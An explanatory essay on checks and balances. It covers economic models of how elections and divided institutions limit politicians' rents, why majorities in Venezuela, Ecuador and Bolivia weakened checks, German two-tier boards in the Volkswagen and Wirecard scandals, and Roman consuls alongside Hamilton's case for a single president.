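Madison relied on voters as the main control over the government and added internal checks as a precaution. Economists have modeled how much voters gain from these checks and whether voters will always want them, assuming that politicians steal whenever they benefit from it. In one model, checks protect voters very well. In another, a majority has good reason to abolish them, as majorities in Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia did between 1999 and 2009.

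The models measure abuse in rents, meaning what office holders take for themselves at the expense of those they serve. Bribes and stolen funds are the obvious examples, but economists often also count money diverted to a party and even plain mismanagement.

### What elections can do alone

Suppose a single incumbent governs and no other body can interfere. The government collects 100 each term, and the incumbent decides how much to spend on public services and how much to keep. Voters can't stop the theft while it happens. They can only agree in advance on how much they expect to receive, then re-elect or replace the incumbent based on what they got. Acemoglu (2022), in *Political Economy Lecture 10*, credits this set-up to Robert Barro and John Ferejohn. The main idea is that voters let the politician keep just enough money to make losing office a real loss.

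The amount voters must leave the incumbent depends on how much the incumbent values future money. Suppose money next term is worth half as much to the incumbent as money now (a discount factor of 0.5). An incumbent who takes all the revenue gets 100 and then loses the election. An incumbent who keeps 50 each term and wins every election gets 50 now, another 50 next term that is worth 25 today, then 12.5, and so on, for a total of 100. The two choices are equally good, so 50 is the least that voters can leave. If they left only 40, keeping 40 each term would be worth 80, and the incumbent would take the 100 instead. In general, with revenue *y* and discount factor *δ*, voters must leave at least (1 − *δ*)*y* each term, which here is (1 − 0.5) × 100 = 50.

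Voters need to leave less for a more patient incumbent, only 10 of the 100 if the discount factor is 0.9. They can also demand more if the office is worth having for other reasons, such as the salary or the prestige. Acemoglu (2017), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, writes this extra benefit as *R* and shows that voters can get at most *δ*(*R* + *y*). With a discount factor of 0.5, voters can demand 70 of the 100 if holding office is worth an extra 40 a term, instead of 50 if it is worth nothing extra.

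These figures are the best voters can hope for. They are based on the assumption that all voters hold the incumbent to the same standard, which Persson (2020), in *Partisan Politics and Political Agency*, calls unrealistic but useful for finding the upper limit. They also require voters to know what public services should cost. When only the incumbent knows this, the incumbent keeps more.

Even with perfect information, the good outcome is only one of several that could last, because elections discipline politicians only if they believe good behaviour will get them re-elected. An incumbent who expects to lose regardless will take all 100, and voters then have no reason to re-elect that incumbent.

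### Adding a second body

Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, asked what changes when voters face both an executive and a legislature. The politicians in each want rents and want to stay in office. As before, voters set a standard, the politicians choose a policy, and voters decide whether to keep them. But the result now depends on how the constitution divides the policy decision between the two bodies.

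Giving each body its own access to the money makes voters worse off. In an earlier working paper, *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (1996), the three economists called this a "common pool" problem. Suppose the executive and the legislature can each draw on the same 100 without the other's permission, and voters try to leave them 25 each, splitting the earlier 50 between them. Staying honest is worth 50 in total to each body, but grabbing everything except the other's 25 yields 75 at once, so both will grab.

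Voters have to leave each body 33.3 to keep it honest. Each body then gets 66.7 whether it stays honest or takes everything the other body leaves. The public ends up with 33.3, compared with 50 under a single incumbent, because both bodies are tempted to take nearly everything and voters have to pay each of them not to.

The remedy in the 1997 paper requires that the bodies have opposed interests and that neither can make policy without the other. Forteza and Pereyra (2017), in *The trade-off between governance and checks and balances*, turn this idea into a simple procedure. The executive decides how much politicians may keep in total, and the legislature then decides who gets it.

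We can find the outcome by working backwards. If the executive allows politicians to keep 40, the legislature takes all 40. The executive gets nothing, and would get nothing from a larger total either. Since the executive also dislikes seeing the legislature get rich, its best choice is to allow no rents, and the public gets the full 100. This happens even though neither branch is honest. The legislature would take the money if it could, and the executive withholds it only because it would get none of it. The accounting rule thus sets ambition against ambition, as Madison proposed.

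Real checks will not drive rents to zero. How far rents fall depends largely on what happens when the two bodies fail to agree. If a deadlock leaves last year's budget in force, for example, a body that benefited from that budget can refuse every proposal. Real executives can also bargain for a share of the money by threatening a veto.

Opposed interests also help voters by bringing out information. If only one politician knows that a bridge costs 60, they can report 80 and keep the extra 20. If the executive and the legislature both know the cost, but only one of them would get the extra 20, the other gains by exposing the lie.

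But all of this assumes that the two bodies can't make a side deal. Suppose the executive agrees to release the whole 100 in return for half of it. Together they can then take 100 once, as the lone incumbent could, and voters must again leave them a combined 50 a term to prevent it, so voters gain nothing from having a second body.

Such a deal is hard to make because the legislature moves last and could keep all the money, so the executive needs some assurance that the legislature will pay. A shared party can provide this, since its leaders can punish members who break a promise. American legislators' loyalty to their parties is therefore a problem for this model as well as for Madison. The risk of collusion is greater in parliamentary systems, where the legislature normally chooses the executive. Persson and colleagues thought separation could still help voters there if the rules for appointing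 a government prevented collusion.

Some evidence suggests that mutual checks reduce rents. *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026) compares the wealth of politicians who won elections with that of the runners-up. In constituencies where the winner faced weak checks from other politicians, the winner's assets grew 16% relative to the runner-up's. Where the checks were strong, there was no statistically significant difference, though there may have been one too small to detect. This is what the theory predicts, but wealth is only an indirect measure of theft.

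### Why a majority might prefer an unchecked president

Voters sometimes give up checks even though they benefit from them. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) proposes that they do so knowing what they will lose, because checks leave a president with few rents, which makes the president cheap to bribe.

Their model has a poor majority and a rich minority. The poor want the government to tax incomes and pay them the proceeds. They have the votes to elect a president from their own group, who cares about the poor but also wants rents. The rich can't win elections, but they may be able to organise and bribe the president to pay the poor less.

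Voters first hold a referendum on whether to have checks, and then elect a president and a legislator. Everyone learns only afterwards whether the rich have managed to organise. If they have, they offer bribes. The politicians then set taxes, payments to the poor and their own rents. Under checks, the legislator can change how the rents are divided. The legislator would keep them all, so the president allows none, for the same reason as in Forteza and Pereyra's procedure.

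Suppose a president with no checks has tax revenue of 100 and chooses the split he or she prefers, keeping 20 and giving the poor 80. The president could have kept 21 but preferred to leave the last unit with the poor. To get the president to cut the poor's share by 10, the rich would have to pay at least 10, so they would gain nothing.

With checks, the president gives the poor all 100 and keeps nothing. A small bribe is then worth a great deal to the president, who will give up much more of the poor's money to get it, so the rich gain by paying.

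The poor have to compare a certain loss with an uncertain one. Without checks, they always lose the president's rents, which Acemoglu and his co-authors call *R*\*. With checks, they lose nothing if the rich fail to organise, but lose some larger amount, *L*, if the rich succeed. If the rich succeed with probability *q*, the expected loss under checks is *q* × *L*. The majority will vote against checks when

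*q* × *L* > *R*\*.

The size of *L* depends on how much the president cares about money. If the president cares about little else, a bribe can turn the whole of the tax revenue away from the poor. That revenue is *τ̄ȳ*, the highest possible tax rate multiplied by average income (the model sets the population at one). The condition becomes

*q* > *R*\* / (*τ̄ȳ*).

With rents of 20 and revenue of 100, the poor are better off without checks once the chance of bribery is above 20%.

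If the president cares more about the poor, the rich can't buy as much. The bribe has to make up, in the president's own estimation, for the harm to the poor. Let *v*(*R*) be the satisfaction that the president gets from an amount of money *R*, and *v*′(*R*) the satisfaction from a little more. The poor then lose *v*(*R*\*)/*v*′(*R*\*), and the condition is

*q* > *v*′(*R*\*)*R*\* / *v*(*R*\*).

For example, if satisfaction grows with the square root of money, the poor lose twice the rents, or 40 when the rents are 20. They will keep the checks unless the chance of bribery is above 50%, so checks are safer to keep when the president is harder to corrupt.

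The model has several other implications:

- If the rich can never bribe the president, the majority always wants checks. In the basic model, if they always can, the majority never does.
- When presidents care mostly about money, a larger potential tax revenue makes checks less attractive, because the poor have more to lose from a bribe. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that this applies to countries with valuable natural resources, which are easy to tax or nationalise.
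- In a version where the president's rents depend on inequality, more inequality also makes the majority readier to give up checks.
- The rich gain from being better organised only up to a point. Beyond it, the majority removes the checks and the rich lose their influence over the president.

Courts also affect whether voters keep checks. If judges who can't be bribed catch half of all attempts at bribery, the chance of a successful bribe falls by half. In the first example above, a majority that faces a 30% chance of a successful bribe would abandon checks. Such courts would lower the chance to 15%, and the majority would keep the checks. Judges who take bribes protect the poor much less, because the rich can pay the judge as well as the president.

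The gain from one check depends on whether another is working. Limits on the president's rents benefit the majority when something else stops the rich from buying the president, but can leave the majority worse off when nothing does.

### The votes in Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia

Acemoglu and his co-authors applied the model to three countries where voters approved new constitutions that strengthened a left-wing president.

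| Country | Vote | In favour | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | New constitution, December 1999 | 72% | A legislature with one house, and more legislative power for the president |
| Ecuador | Whether to hold a constitutional convention, April 2007 | 82% | The convention dissolved Congress |
| Ecuador | New constitution, 28 September 2008 | 64% | The president could dissolve the legislature once in a term and seek re-election |
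| Bolivia | New constitution, 25 January 2009 | 61% | The president could seek re-election, and many appointments no longer needed a supermajority |

Ecuador fits the model best because its voters twice elected a president who promised to help them and then changed sides. Abdalá Bucaram won the presidency in 1996 by promising redistribution, then adopted spending cuts, and street protests forced him out within a year. Another president was elected on a left-wing platform, abandoned it, and fell to an uprising in 2005.

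Rafael Correa won the next election by promising to break the hold of the old parties and the banks. His party ran no candidates for Congress because he intended to replace it. The party won 80 of the 130 seats in the convention that wrote the new constitution. In a speech to Congress in March 2007, Correa said his government was "not for sale" and mocked opponents who were looking for the man with the bag, meaning a bag of bribe money.

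Venezuela had a similar history. Two parties had shared power since 1958. Carlos Andrés Pérez campaigned against free-market reforms and then carried them out. Hugo Chávez, who had led a failed coup against Pérez in 1992, won the presidency in 1998. He said he wanted to replace a democracy that served only "the interests of the oligarchical sectors".

Many of the later changes in Venezuela came from the legislature rather than from referendums. It let Chávez rule by decree for a year in 2000 and for 18 months in both 2007 and 2010. In 2004 it enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 and let itself confirm new ones by simple majority. Five judges resigned in protest, which left Chávez 17 seats to fill. Voters refused him once, in December 2007, when they narrowly rejected a package that would have abolished presidential term limits. They approved abolishing the limits in 2009.

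In Bolivia, Evo Morales's party had a majority in the constitutional assembly but not the two thirds it needed to control the text. It wanted a one-house legislature and unlimited re-election, and got neither. Even so, a law passed in early 2010 let Morales appoint five Supreme Court justices and ten judges of the constitutional tribunal. Bolivians do not seem to have felt they were losing their democracy. In the Latinobarómetro survey, the share who said they were satisfied with it rose from 24% in 2005 to 50% in 2009.

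This is suggestive but weak evidence for the particular mechanism. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three presidents argued that checks make a president cheap to buy. The presidents repeatedly said that a rich elite controlled the legislature and the parties. A president who wants more power has an obvious reason to say this whether or not it is true, so the speeches are better evidence of what voters found persuasive than of how the elite operated.

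### Gridlock and other explanations

Forteza and Pereyra offer a simpler account, in which voters remove checks because the checks block reforms they want. They point out that in the 1990s voters also supported Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Carlos Menem in Argentina, who weakened the checks on their power to carry out free-market reforms. Rich elites favoured many of these reforms, such as privatisation, so they would have had no reason to bribe a president to stop them. Fear of bribery therefore explains voters' support for weaker checks much better under left-wing presidents than under right-wing ones.

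In their model, the executive proposes a reform and the legislature always prefers the status quo. Voters do not know for certain whether the country needs the reform. If they keep the checks, there is no reform and there are no rents. They can instead grant the executive special powers, and then the reform happens and the executive takes as much in rents as possible.

Suppose that they think it does with probability *p*, and count the harm from the wrong policy as 1. Keeping the checks has an expected cost of *p*, because the country may go without a reform that it needs. Granting special powers costs 1 − *p*, for the chance that the reform is a mistake, plus the cost of the rents. Voters will therefore grant the powers when

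2*p* − 1 > the cost of the rents.

Voters who are 80% sure the country needs the reform will accept rents up to 0.6 times as harmful as the wrong policy, while voters who are only 50% sure will accept none.

The president knows more than the voters do and has a strong incentive to announce a crisis. Voters can believe the announcement if the president's preferences are close to theirs. They learn nothing from it if the president wants the reform regardless, or wants the rents badly enough. Forteza and Pereyra show that voters may still grant the powers based on their prior beliefs, and that they will then sometimes get a harmful reform while the president also takes rents.

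Political scientists have also attributed Chávez's success in Venezuela to economic decline, to rising oil prices that paid for redistribution, and to disgust with corruption in the old parties. Economic decline explains why voters wanted a new president but not why they wanted fewer limits on him, and disgust with corruption would normally be a reason for more checks. The oil explanation is compatible with the bribery model, since oil increases the revenue that the poor stand to lose. The bribery model leaves out the rise of indigenous politics, which was important in Bolivia.

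Gridlock is probably the better general explanation, because it covers presidents of the left and the right. But it doesn't explain what happened in Ecuador before Correa. Bucaram abandoned his own programme, and a stronger presidency would not have helped voters who complained that presidents kept giving in. Bribery or pressure from the rich could explain his reversal, but so could an empty treasury.

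The two accounts suggest different ways to protect checks. If the problem is bribery, honest courts and limits on the political influence of money would help. If it is gridlock, voters need some lawful way to get a reform through a legislature that always refuses. Telling voters that an unchecked president will steal doesn't help much in either account, because they already expect that.

### How many voters punish their own side

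Most attacks on checks are never put to a referendum. When a president ignores a court ruling or bypasses the legislature, voters have to decide at the next election whether to respond. Responding may mean voting for a party whose policies they dislike.

Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik measured how many Americans would do this in *Democracy in America?* (2020). They showed 1,691 people pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature and asked which one they would vote for. Each profile gave the candidate's party, policy positions and personal background, all varied at random. Some candidates had also taken an undemocratic position, such as saying that a governor of their own party should ignore rulings by judges appointed by the other party, or should rule by executive order if the other party's legislators would not cooperate. Other candidates supported closing polling stations in the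 other party's areas or prosecuting journalists.

Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7% of their vote share on average. But many of the random pairings were unlike real elections, because both candidates could belong to the same party or hold policies unusual for their party. When Graham and Svolik looked only at realistic pairings, the loss fell to about 3.5%. Only about 13% of respondents would desert an undemocratic candidate of their own party for one from the other party. Democrats and Republicans were about equally lenient towards their own side.

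A loss of 3.5% would defeat a candidate only in a close race. Moderates who saw little difference between the candidates' policies were the most willing to punish undemocratic behaviour, and did so at about four times the rate of voters who strongly preferred one candidate.

The experiment may overstate how much voters would punish real politicians. It presented each violation as a plain fact, whereas a real candidate would deny it or say the other party had done worse. Graham and Svolik therefore also studied a real case. Greg Gianforte, the Republican candidate in Montana's 2017 special election for Congress, assaulted a reporter the night before election day and still won. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare votes cast before and after the attack.

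*In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right* (2023), by Svolik and three colleagues, extended the candidate experiment to seven European countries, including Germany, Poland and Sweden. Supporters of the illiberal right and people with little interest in politics were especially willing to tolerate undemocratic candidates. In the United States, by contrast, supporters of the two parties behaved much alike. But in both places, a politician who attacks the checks can count on keeping many votes.

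This matters for the simple model of the lone incumbent, which assumes that a thief always loses the next election. Suppose instead that an incumbent who takes everything still has an 80% chance of winning each election, because most supporters would rather keep a thief than elect the other party. Taking all 100 every term is now worth about 167 to the incumbent. For honesty to be worth as much, voters would have to let the incumbent keep 83.3 of the 100 each term, instead of 50.

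A second body can make up for some of this, since an executive who gets nothing from a larger total has little reason to approve it, however loyal the voters are. But this works only if the executive follows the procedure. Nothing in either model stops a president from spending money without the legislature's consent or ignoring the judges who object. People outside the government have to penalize a president who does this, and they must care enough about the breach to act even if they like the president's policies.

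Polarisation leaves fewer voters willing to defend checks when their defence would be most useful. In *Separation of Powers with Ideological Parties*, Forteza and Pereyra conclude that checks unambiguously benefit voters when the parties are far apart and elections are uncompetitive. Graham and Svolik found that as the candidates' platforms move apart, fewer voters are willing to vote for the other party's candidate to defend a democratic principle.

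## Two-tier boards in Germany, Volkswagen and Wirecard

Large German companies have a two-tier board. The management board runs the business, and the supervisory board appoints and monitors the managers. This is one of the closest parallels in ordinary company law to Madison's separate branches, with shareholders and employees electing the supervisory board as voters would. Yet two of Germany's worst corporate scandals happened under this design. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars programmed to cheat emissions tests, and the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after reporting money that probably never existed.

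### What each board can do

Under the *Stock Corporation Act* (1965), the management board runs the company "on its own responsibility". The supervisory board can't take over management, and shareholders can vote on a management question only if the managers ask them to. The supervisory board appoints each manager for up to five years at a time and sets their pay. It can dismiss a manager early only for "grave cause", such as gross neglect of duty or a vote of no confidence by the shareholders. Nobody may sit on both boards, except that a supervisor who stops supervising can stand in for a missing manager for up to a year.

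The supervisory board can also block certain transactions. The by-laws or the board itself must list the types that need its consent, which might include large acquisitions and loans. If the board refuses, the managers can appeal to the shareholders' meeting, which can override the refusal with three quarters of the votes cast, much as a legislature can override a president's veto.

The veto has two weaknesses. A supervisory board that trusts its managers can require its consent for only a few kinds of deal. And because the law doesn't let a company restrict its managers' authority to sign contracts with outsiders, a deal signed without consent will usually still bind the company. The managers would have broken their duty and could face dismissal and a claim for damages.

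The relationship is also more one-sided than Madison wanted, because the supervisory board appoints the management board. The managers' main advantage is information, since they write most of the reports that the supervisors read. The Act is meant to offset this by letting any supervisor demand a report to the whole supervisory board at any time, and by letting that board inspect the company's books and cash or hire experts to do so.

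### Employee seats and the casting vote

The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) gives employees half the supervisory seats in companies with more than 2,000 workers. The board has 12, 16 or 20 members, depending on the size of the workforce, and trade unions hold two or three of the employees' seats. Electing a chair requires the votes of two thirds of the members. If no candidate gets them, the shareholders' representatives choose the chair and the employees' representatives choose the vice-chair.

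Suppose a board of 20 splits ten to ten on whether to approve an acquisition. If a second vote also ties, the chair has a casting vote and the shareholders' side wins. Appointing a manager takes longer. The first vote requires two thirds, or 14 of the 20. If it fails, a committee with two members from each side has a month to propose a candidate, who needs 11 votes. The chair has a casting vote only if that second vote also fails.

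Employees can therefore delay and bargain, but the owners win if they stay united. If one shareholder representative changes sides, the employees win 11 to 9.

### Volkswagen before the scandal

Volkswagen's owners had different interests. In 2015 the Porsche and Piëch families controlled just over half of the votes at shareholders' meetings through a holding company, the state of Lower Saxony had 20%, and Qatar had 17%. Lower Saxony filled two of the ten shareholder seats on the supervisory board. Its ministers and the ten employee representatives all wanted to protect jobs in the state, and together they had 12 of the board's 20 votes.

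Volkswagen also has its own law, dating from 1960. The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* preserves a clause of that law requiring two thirds of the supervisory board to approve building or moving a factory, so the employee representatives can block a move by themselves. The Volkswagen law also raises the majority required for major shareholder resolutions from the usual 75% to more than 80%, which gives Lower Saxony a veto.

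These checks could restrain even the most powerful person in the company. Ferdinand Piëch was chief executive from 1993 to 2002 and then chaired the supervisory board. In April 2015 he told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that he was keeping his distance from Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive. Employee representatives, Lower Saxony and Piëch's cousin Wolfgang Porsche supported Winterkorn. They outvoted Piëch five to one on the board's steering committee, and he resigned.

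But under this balance, nobody had much reason to ask about exhaust gases. Each group was mainly defending jobs, factories or the value of its shares, and diesel sales helped all three.

An earlier case at Volkswagen involved the kind of side deal that undermines checks in the economists' models. In 2007 a court convicted Peter Hartz, the management board member for personnel, over nearly €2 million in secret bonuses to Klaus Volkert. Volkert led the works council, which represents employees inside the company, and sat on the supervisory board that was supposed to oversee Hartz.

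### What Volkswagen's boards knew

In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University found that two Volkswagen models emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than US limits allowed. Volkswagen later disclosed that Winterkorn's weekend mail on 23 May 2014 included a memo about the findings, but the company did not know whether he had read it. On 27 July 2015 he attended a meeting where managers discussed the American diesel problem.

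On 2 September the supervisory board's steering committee proposed extending Winterkorn's contract to the end of 2018. The next day, Volkswagen representatives admitted the cheating to US regulators, who made it public on 18 September. Winterkorn resigned five days later, and the steering committee said that he had known nothing about the manipulation.

Olaf Lies, a Lower Saxony minister on the supervisory board, told the BBC that the board had learned of the problem only shortly before the media. But according to press reports in 2017, Piëch told prosecutors that he had warned senior members of the supervisory board early in 2015, which they denied. If he did warn them, they knew enough to demand a report but didn't use that power. Otherwise, the power was useless because they didn't know what to ask about. Volkswagen never published the full findings of its first outside investigation,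 so it is hard to tell which account is correct.

The courts have established more about the company than about its supervisors. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in the United States. Germany's Federal Court of Justice found in 2020 that the company had deliberately deceived the German vehicle regulator to increase its profits. In 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud, none of whom had sat on either of the group's boards.

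The supervisory board, which represents the company in disputes with its managers, hired another law firm to examine their liability. In March 2021 the board concluded that Winterkorn had breached his duties after 27 July 2015 by failing to clear up the matter promptly and fully. He denied this but agreed to pay about €11 million.

After the scandal, Volkswagen again chose a former manager to lead its supervisory board. Hans Dieter Pötsch, its finance director since 2003, became chair in October 2015. German law normally makes former managers of a listed company wait two years before joining its supervisory board, a rule that did not exist when Piëch made the same move in 2002. But the law exempts candidates nominated by shareholders with more than 25% of the votes, and the families had twice that. As a former finance director, Pötsch understood the business very well, but he now led the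 board responsible for investigating a period in which he had been a manager.

### What Wirecard's supervisors asked for

Wirecard's supervisory board was much weaker. It had three members until 2016, then five, and none of them represented employees. Tina Kleingarn, an investment banker who sat on the board, told a German parliamentary inquiry about her time there (Deutscher Bundestag, 2020).

Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, had recently published a report accusing Wirecard of misconduct. Kleingarn asked the chair about it before her election in June 2016, and he assured her that the accusations were baseless and that the auditor was looking into them. Once on the board, she asked several times for an audit committee but did not get one. The law let the supervisory board create one without the managers' approval.

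In March 2017 Kleingarn told the chief executive, Markus Braun, that she was not getting enough information to approve acquisitions and loan guarantees. Each question got only a partial answer, which raised more questions. She proposed minimum standards for approval requests, and Braun agreed, but she was unhappy with how the company carried them out. She voted against some of the board's resolutions on loans.

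About a week before the board met on 5 April 2017 to approve the accounts, the supervisors heard that the auditor, EY, might refuse to sign them. Documents were missing, including some about business that Wirecard did through outside partners in Asia and elsewhere. That business later turned out to be the centre of the fraud. The company supplied the documents at the last minute and EY signed.

That summer the supervisors had 24 hours to decide whether to reappoint Braun and the chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek. Kleingarn supported both men but objected to the rush. She resigned later that year, writing that there were not enough "Checks and Balances" between the boards and that the managers treated supervision as a burden.

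Even the supervisory board's annual report to shareholders came from the company's own lawyers. Kleingarn pointed out a false sentence in the draft, which described the managers as regularly discussing quarterly and half-yearly results with the supervisors before publication. The chair confirmed that the sentence would be changed, but it stayed in the report.

Kleingarn was probably the most persistent of the supervisors, yet she told the inquiry that she had trusted the managers and never imagined fraud. It is hard for one person to exercise a board's powers. Kleingarn could demand reports by herself, but she needed a majority to send in experts or refuse a guarantee.

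Separate selection was weak elsewhere in the group too. Some of the guarantees covered loans made by Wirecard's own bank. A paper of the Deutscher Bundestag (2021) records criticism that the supervisory boards of the bank and its parent had largely the same members, who therefore oversaw both the lender and the guarantor.

### From the first accusations to the collapse

The *Financial Times* published allegations about Wirecard's Singapore office in January and February 2019. Wirecard hired a law firm, then corrected some errors in its 2018 accounts, and EY raised no objection. The supervisory board did not have an audit committee until that year. In October, after further allegations, Wirecard commissioned a special investigation from another accounting firm, KPMG.

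KPMG's report appeared at the end of April 2020. In *Rede zum Fall Wirecard am 02.07.2020*, a speech to parliament, Hauer (2020) cited a page showing about €1 billion missing from trust accounts. In June EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts. *EY and Germany's Finance Minister Blamed for Oversight Failings in Wirecard Collapse* (Insurance Journal, 2021) reports that Wirecard filed for insolvency after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in the Philippines probably did not exist.

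The supervisors could have sent experts to check the cash in 2016, when Kleingarn first asked about the accusations. Wirecard didn't commission an investigation of this kind until more than three years later. In 2022 a Munich court declared the company's 2017 and 2018 accounts void. Marsalek had fled, but Braun went on trial for fraud in Munich that December and denied the charges.

Many of the weaknesses had been public, but investors bought Wirecard's shares anyway. Listed German companies must declare each year where they depart from a national governance code, and a draft motion put to the Deutscher Bundestag (2020) noted that Wirecard's boards had declared many departures.

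A reform passed in 2021 dealt with several of Kleingarn's complaints. Listed companies must now have an audit committee, and their supervisory boards need one expert in accounting and another in auditing. Any member of the audit committee can get information from the heads of relevant departments through the committee's chair, without asking the management board first. But the management board must be told immediately, which could warn a dishonest manager, and the department heads still work for the managers they might expose.

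### Evidence from larger groups of companies

Two scandals are not enough to show that two boards work worse than one. Enron, the American energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001, had a single board. A fairer comparison needs many companies with each structure, and France is useful for this because companies there have been free to choose between the two since 1966.

Belot, Ginglinger and colleagues (2014) found in *Freedom of choice between unitary and two-tier boards* that French chief executives are more likely to lose their jobs after poor results if the company has two boards. They take this as a sign of closer monitoring. Companies tended to choose two boards if insiders could easily enrich themselves, and one if the business was hard for outsiders to understand.

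The second pattern fits a model by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, in which a chief executive who expects tough monitoring tells the board less. Supervision can therefore leave the board with less of the information it needs to supervise, which is a serious problem in a complicated business. An earlier version of the French study, *Lessons from The French Exception*, also found that companies already well monitored by markets and institutions were less likely to have two boards.

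The French companies chose their own structure, so some of the difference in dismissals may come from the kind of company that chooses two boards. *Unpacking Board Model Choice in Europe* examined 147,000 companies in 14 countries and found that the choice was associated with who owned the company and with the personal characteristics of its directors. Dismissing managers after poor results also works only if the reported results are accurate, and Wirecard was reporting growth of about 30% a year.

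The evidence on employee directors is stronger because a change in the law decided which companies had them. Germany had required stock corporations to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board. In August 1994 it abolished the requirement for smaller companies incorporated after that date. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared companies incorporated before and after the cutoff, using social security records that cover German workers and their employers. To rule out the effects of other changes over the same period, it also made the comparison for limited liability companies, whose rules had stayed the same.

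Jäger and colleagues found no effect on wages or on the share of income going to workers. Companies with employee directors had 40 to 50% more capital in the long term, although critics had predicted that owners would invest less for fear that workers would use their seats to claim the returns. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported no clear effect on profitability or borrowing costs.

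The study is good evidence that a minority of employee directors does not cripple a company. It is less informative about Volkswagen, where employees hold half the seats and have a state government as an ally. It also did not measure whether employee directors uncover misconduct.

### A chair who is not the chief executive

Most British and American companies have a single board on which managers and outsiders sit together. Many have someone other than the chief executive chair the board, as a substitute for a second board. This separates power less, since the chief executive usually still sits and votes on the board that supervises the managers. But a single board has some advantages, since American directors can usually dismiss a chief executive without showing grave cause, and outside directors hear the same discussions as the insiders.

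Dalton and colleagues (1998), in *Meta-Analytic Reviews of Board Composition, Leadership Structure, and Financial Performance*, pooled 31 studies of board leadership and found little evidence that separating the roles of chair and chief executive was systematically related to financial performance. *CEO Duality* (2014), a later review by Krause, Semadeni and Cannella, reached a similar conclusion.

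An average effect close to zero can include benefits in some companies and harm in others. In a 2013 study of companies that had split the roles, Krause and Semadeni found that performance tended to improve if it had been poor before the split and to worsen if it had been good. The separate chair may also be the previous chief executive, as at Volkswagen, and researchers who look only at job titles will count that person as a check on the successor. Most of this research measures profits or share prices, so it provides little evidence about whether a separate chair prevents fraud.

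### Who stands above both boards

A German company's shareholders come closest to being its supreme guardian. They elect their representatives on the supervisory board and can remove them with three quarters of the votes cast. They also choose the auditor and can override the supervisory board's veto. Hobbes would probably have called a single owner with enough votes to do this the sovereign.

But the shareholders' power has limits. Only employees or their delegates can vote out an employee representative, and this also takes a three-quarters majority. Unions have their own procedure for removing the members they nominate. At Volkswagen, the families could not make major changes to the by-laws without Lower Saxony's support.

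The state set these limits and enforces them. Parliament decided who would break a tied vote, and the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the equal division of seats in 1979. Courts can fill empty seats on the supervisory board and, at the board's request, remove a member for a serious reason. Parliament changed the rules after the Wirecard scandal exposed gaps in them.

Outsiders were also decisive in ending both frauds. American regulators got Volkswagen to confess by threatening to withhold approval for its new diesel models, while journalists, KPMG and eventually EY exposed Wirecard. But some outsiders had made matters worse. EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for years. In February 2019 Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, temporarily banned investors from betting on a fall in Wirecard's shares and later filed a criminal complaint against *Financial Times* journalists. Bloomberg Law's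 *German ‘Siege Mentality’ Blamed for Failures in Wirecard Scandal* (2021) reports that opposition parties, after an inquiry with about 100 witnesses, concluded that the German authorities had systematically failed.

A company with a two-tier board therefore still needs a higher authority to settle disputes over the rules and to act when both boards fail. That authority need not be a single supreme guardian, since parliament, courts and regulators in several countries all played a part in these cases. Because authority was divided among them, other people could still uncover the fraud when BaFin sided with Wirecard.

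## Two executives of equal rank, from Roman consuls to co-chief executives

A German supervisory board appoints the management board it oversees, so the two are not quite equal. A dual executive, by contrast, has two heads of equal rank, each able to restrain the other. The Roman Republic was led by two consuls in this way for nearly five centuries, and a few large companies have tried something similar with pairs of chief executives.

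### The Roman consuls

From about 509 BC, Roman citizens elected two consuls every year. The consuls commanded the armies and presided over the Senate, and each could veto the other's actions. When both were in Rome, they took turns by the month to hold the fasces, the bundles of rods that symbolised authority, so usually only one consul acted at a time.

In theory, the Roman consulship met all four conditions for a working mutual check. The two consuls held equal rank, each could veto the other, and voters chose them both. Each also had a motive to use his veto, since he had only a year to make his name and his colleague's success could overshadow his own.

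The consuls did not always use their power to check each other. In 216 BC both marched against Hannibal with a single army and commanded it on alternate days. According to the historians Polybius and Livy, Aemilius Paullus advised against fighting at Cannae, but Terentius Varro gave battle on his own day and lost most of the army. Polybius was close to Paullus's family and may have been unfair to Varro. Still, alternating command removed the mutual check by letting each consul risk the whole army alone.

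In an emergency, a consul, usually at the Senate's request, could name a dictator, who outranked both consuls and had no colleague to veto him. The dictator was a supreme guardian, but another official chose him, and he had to step down when he finished his task, or after six months at most. The office had fallen out of use by 82 BC, when Sulla, who had just won a civil war, revived it without a time limit. Sulla later resigned voluntarily. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, and a group of senators murdered him.

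Caesar had already shown how weak a veto could be. In 59 BC he was consul with Marcus Bibulus, who tried to block Caesar's law granting land to veterans and the poor. Caesar's supporters drove Bibulus out of the Forum. Bibulus spent much of the year at home announcing bad omens, which should have invalidated Caesar's official acts, but Caesar ignored them. Romans joked that the two consuls that year were Julius and Caesar. The two men had equal legal powers, but Caesar had the veterans' support and Bibulus could not enforce his veto.

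### Hamilton's case for a single president

Alexander Hamilton, arguing for a single president in *The Federalist 70* (1788), wrote that quarrels between the consuls had often harmed Rome and that having two had brought no particular advantage. He gave two reasons why the quarrels had not done more damage. In the early Republic, he thought, both consuls came from the patricians, the hereditary upper class, and stood together to defend its privileges. Later they divided the work by lot, and one governed Rome while the other commanded in the distant provinces. If Hamilton was right, the consuls kept the peace through a shared interest or separate jobs rather than by checking each other.

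Hamilton objected to a plural executive partly because it would cause delay. Disagreement in a legislature can be useful because it slows down bad laws, but an executive has to act, and hesitation in war can be disastrous. He also thought that having several executives "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". When a joint decision goes wrong, each can blame the others, and the public can't tell whom to remove or punish.

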